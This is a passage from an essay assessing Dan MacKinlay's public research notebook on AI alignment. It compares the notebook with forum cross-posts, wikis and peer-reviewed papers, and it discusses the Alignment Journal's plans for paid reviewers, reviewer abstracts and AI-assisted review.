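The LessWrong copy of the opponent-shaping essay leaves out all the mathematical appendices and the worked example in which MacKinlay solves for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. He explains that he didn't want to spend hours retyping equations, and he invites readers to visit the notebook and watch him "struggle with entry-level calculus". Unfortunately, this separates the calculation from the discussion thread, so LessWrong readers had to leave the forum to check his working.

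The LessWrong copy still contains the mistaken claim that two agents reform five in the harvesting game. It also gives the same reason for wanting to play against an opponent-shaping agent twice in a row, in nearly the same words.

The forum copy of the career essay is a bit worse. Its "Appendices" section contains only "See the original post", although the text relies on those appendices for its derivations. Some references appear as raw citation keys, which Quarto would have turned into proper citations. One paragraph begins with advice to the author: "I'd suggest placing this just before the first plot in Part B". A chatbot or a human editor presumably wrote that, and MacKinlay forgot to delete it. None of the commenters mentioned it.

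The forum did add criticism. Readers found the fault in the calculator and the gap in the treatment of animal welfare, and one pointed MacKinlay to someone else's warnings about failed career changes. One reader also wondered why the essay hadn't attracted more upvotes, and guessed that the mathematics had put people off. If so, votes partly measure how easy a post is to read, and a low score is weak evidence about whether the argument is correct.

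MacKinlay also told forum readers that they could edit the essay's source, including the programs that draw its charts, on GitHub, a site for sharing code and text. But neither thread records a change to the notebook version, and MacKinlay didn't say whether he had fixed the calculator. He also has to make each correction twice, because he maintains two copies of the essay.

Both cross-posts have an "epistemic status", a short note on how sure the author is of what follows. In the career essay, MacKinlay calls his model "a solid back-of-the-envelope analysis", and in the other he tells readers to expect errors. Without these notes, readers who don't know him would have to guess how confident he was in his equations.

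### Four accounts of singular learning theory

Someone who wants to learn singular learning theory can read MacKinlay's page or the entry on the nLab, a wiki about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Liam Carroll's *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a series of LessWrong posts, teaches the theory step by step. There is also a paper on the local learning coefficient by Lau and colleagues, which went through peer review for a 2025 conference on AI and statistics.

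| Text | Who checks it? | Does it change? | How does a reader find it? | How can one cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacKinlay's page | MacKinlay | Yes, in place | Web search, the front page, related links | Address and the date of reading |
| nLab entry | Other editors of the wiki | Yes, and the wiki keeps old revisions | Web search, links from other entries | Address and revision number |
| *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* | LessWrong readers, in comments | Little | Web search, the forum's topic page | Author, title and date |
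| Lau and colleagues | Conference reviewers | No, though the preprint has dated versions | Literature search, citations in other papers | Volume and page numbers |

The paper is the safest of the four to cite, because outside experts had to approve it and the citation points to nine pages that will not change. Lau and colleagues posted their preprint on 23 August 2023 and revised it on 30 September 2024, and both dates appear with the paper. The dates matter because an early version had a different title and put more emphasis on the mathematics, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. If the student with the wrong temperature had copied the mistake from an early draft like this one, anyone could open that draft and find it.

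Formal publication is slow. The paper took well over a year to get from preprint to proceedings, and its text can't include later results, such as the finding that 1/log *n* can be too small a value for *β*.

The best argument for a notebook is that MacKinlay could add that finding to his page in five minutes, but he has to notice it and make the time. In December 2025, the summary of his page on *Welcome to Dan's brain* still gave 1/log *n*, though the notes underneath are separate and may have been more up to date. He has hundreds of other subjects to attend to, so a reader can't assume that a page is current just because he is able to change it.

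Carroll's series is probably the best place for a beginner to start, because it presents the ideas in order and readers can ask about any step that confuses them. It is also the most likely to be out of date, since it came out shortly before the preprint and so doesn't cover the sampling method described there.

Anyone who spots an error in a wiki can fix it, but nobody in particular is responsible for doing so, which is how LessWrong's topic page on the theory came to have a misspelling as its first word. The nLab has the same problem in principle, though its editors include many mathematicians, who are likely to care more about mathematical errors than the average web user.

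These four texts serve different purposes, so it makes sense to use more than one. MacKinlay's page is most useful to someone who understands the basic idea and wants to know which sampler to run and where to get the code. That reader should still go on to the papers to choose settings.

### Other people's notebooks

MacKinlay has said he borrowed many of his ideas about how to use and present the site from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Alex Reinhart also imitates. In *Notebooks*, Shalizi describes his collection as a mixture of things he finds strange or amusing, reading lists, "hemi-demi-semi-rants" and notes towards works in "glacial" progress. He asks readers for help with any of it, and says he would be even more grateful to hear what he could prune.

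Pruning is a problem for public notebooks. A journal limits its length because editing and reviewing cost money, and new posts on a blog push the old ones out of sight. A notebook has neither limit, so it grows until its owner gets tired of it. The duplicate entry on MacKinlay's front page is a small example of material that hasn't been pruned.

Reinhart says he has carried out Shalizi's idea "with less erudition and insight", and warns visitors that he is boring. He compares his notebooks to a Memex, an imaginary machine from the 1940s that was supposed to store everything its owner had read. By that standard, a notebook succeeds if its owner can find things in it, even if nobody else reads it. MacKinlay also writes for other people, which is harder.

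The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen collects more sources. His page *‘AI safety’ tag* is a long list of papers and links, where a magazine article about looking inside neural networks appears within a few lines of a survey of unsolved problems in alignment, a social media post and a report on a Tesla earnings call. The list is excellent for finding a half-remembered paper from 2024, but harder for a newcomer to use because it doesn't show what to read first. MacKinlay's topic pages cover fewer sources, but they suit a newcomer better because he usually explains why a topic matters and gives his opinion of the methods.

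People who publish their notes also differ on whether anyone should cite them. The site that includes *How these notes are made into HTML pages* has a notice that nothing there is "intended to be cited", because its links keep changing. MacKinlay's pages keep their addresses, so that objection doesn't apply to them, although their wording can still change.

### The Alignment Journal

According to Pablo's (2022) entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a more specialised sister site of LessWrong, said in 2018 that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to provide "much faster and more comprehensive" peer review.

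MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research, are now the managing editors of the Alignment Journal, a project that starts from a more critical view of forums. *An Alignment Journal*, an April 2026 post by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, describes its planned features. They agree that forums are extremely fast and that a few papers there get deep scrutiny, but they complain that the scrutiny goes to whatever is popular, while everything else gets little expert attention. Universities also regard forum comments as informal, so an expert who spends a weekend checking someone's proof there usually gets no reward for it.

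MacKinlay's career essay fits this description quite well. Its readers made useful comments about the assumptions and the software, but none checked a derivation. Still, the founders don't think existing journals and conferences do much better. They think journals are slow and often lack expertise in alignment, and that machine-learning conferences rush their reviewers and overvalue short-term performance gains.

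Their main remedy is to pay reviewers. In one version of the plan, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 per page, double that if the review is excellent, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early, would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also writes a public summary of the paper. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

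They tried a cheaper version at a 2025 conference on alignment, where reviews cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond in the later discussion. The journal may need to pay for the whole conversation, or the conference deadline may have motivated reviewers all along. The trial can't separate these explanations. Some experts can't take the money, including many government researchers and foreign students on certain visas. The journal plans to let them send it to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

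The public summary, which they call a reviewer abstract, is the more original idea. In it, one of the reviewers explains what a paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it, whereas readers normally learn only that reviewers accepted the paper. At the 2025 conference, for instance, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson presented a paper about when a neural network with random settings behaves like a random function. They used the result to propose a conjecture, which is roughly that if a network has a very unlikely property, there is a short explanation for it. An anonymous reviewer wrote that the first result was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but useful.

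MacKinlay's notebook page *Coincidences in computation* appears to cover the same work. Its summary on the front page describes the conjecture and the neural-network model, but not how new the result is. A non-specialist would find that hard to judge alone, and a reviewer abstract can explain it.

Authors who can't agree with the reviewers on the wording of these abstracts may withdraw the paper, even after acceptance, so a reviewer who likes the paper might soften a criticism to save it. The founders worried that the abstracts would cause conflict at the conference, but report that there was very little. This is encouraging, though it could also mean that the reviewers were too polite.

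They are also interested in AI reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers an AI-written review for less than a dollar per paper. In a survey, 46.6% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed problems that people would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The Alignment Journal expects to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that they don't simply agree with it. At such prices, MacKinlay could run an AI review of every technical page in his notebook. This would do more for correctness than the ChatGPT program he published, which only edits the language.

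### Objections from the forum

Despite their doubts about forums, the founders used one to discuss their own plans. *An Alignment Journal*, the first announcement on the journal's blog, has a note directing readers to LessWrong for comments and discussion. The comments were good, and several probably improved the project.

One commenter argued that the most important questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take speculative work that isn't yet clear even to its author. The founders replied that they could only review fields in which they had a good editor, and that even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new technical journal. They asked for a list of model papers to help make the case for philosophy. They later published a scope that includes decision theory and moral philosophy, but conceptual arguments must be "precise enough to be wrong",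 and most of what the commenter had in mind would probably fail that test.

Another reader suggested that authors pay a deposit that they would lose if reviewers rejected the paper as AI-generated rubbish. The founders liked the idea but feared that university administrators wouldn't. When a reader of the April post asked for a filter against such submissions, Riedel answered that editors expected to reject bad papers by hand at first, whether a person or an AI had written them. He left open how soon they would need automated help.

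Someone also asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to try to make certain kinds of research more prestigious. The founders thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit, and said they had enough funding for the first year. They were more open to donations from individual employees. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because current and former employees of AI companies often own shares in them.

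The complaint most relevant to MacKinlay's writing was about style. A commenter said that phrases such as "status-chasing bottleneck" made the announcement sound as if it was written for LessWrong regulars, when the journal also wanted to attract academics from other fields. The founders accepted this and said it was how they tended to talk. Many of MacKinlay's notebook pages have the same problem, though readers can use the links to papers without understanding the insider language.

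The journal has moved more slowly than its founders hoped. They named April 2026 as the earliest date for submissions. Later in the year they announced a board of eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions, and began to invite selected authors to submit. They planned to open submissions to everyone in October. One of the editors is Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the paper on the local learning coefficient and was MacKinlay's intended partner in the failed research proposal.

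Most of the notebook would not get into this journal. Its editors reject surveys without deep synthesis and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now they are also unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction or on the governance and social effects of AI, which probably rules out *Human reward hacking* and the career essay. The opponent-shaping essay would have a better chance, because the journal accepts synthesis that gives real insight. A paid reviewer would probably also have caught the mix-up over which agents were reforming which.

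### Who uses the notebook

Most of the known links to the notebook come from MacKinlay himself. He links to it from the two cross-posts, both from 2025, for the mathematics they omit, and from an undated example program to identify the page the program belongs to. The journal's 2026 staff announcement links to his personal website and mentions as a credential that he has written more than a million words online, though he is one of the two people in charge of the journal. His profile for the Future of Life Institute links to the LessWrong version of the opponent-shaping essay, so he doesn't always send people to the notebook first.

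Only one known link to the notebook is clearly from someone other than MacKinlay. In February 2020 another blogger replied to MacKinlay's description of his site, saying that he loved it and followed many of the same principles. He suggested extending it into a commonplace book, an old kind of scrapbook for quotations and ideas, and warned that the row of buttons for following the site might get cluttered. His advice was about web design and did not concern AI safety.

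The best evidence of practical use is a comment on a forum copy of the career essay. The commenter thanked MacKinlay and said they had shared the essay with advisers in their network. It is unclear whether those advisers read it or changed their advice. Any who did read it probably saw the forum version, which lacks the appendices.

No academic paper, course or reading list is known to cite the notebook as a source on AI alignment. That is very little independent use for a site with so many pages on the subject, written by someone who knows many people in the field.

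Links don't measure readership, however, and they are especially likely to undercount a notebook's readers. A student might find MacKinlay's page on the local learning coefficient, follow a reference to Lau and colleagues, and use their method. The student should cite Lau and colleagues, but will usually have no reason to mention the page that led there. So a notebook could have hardly any citations either because nobody reads it or because the many researchers it helps cite only the papers they found through it. Visitor numbers for the AI safety pages would help to distinguish the two cases, and MacKinlay is best placed to publish them.
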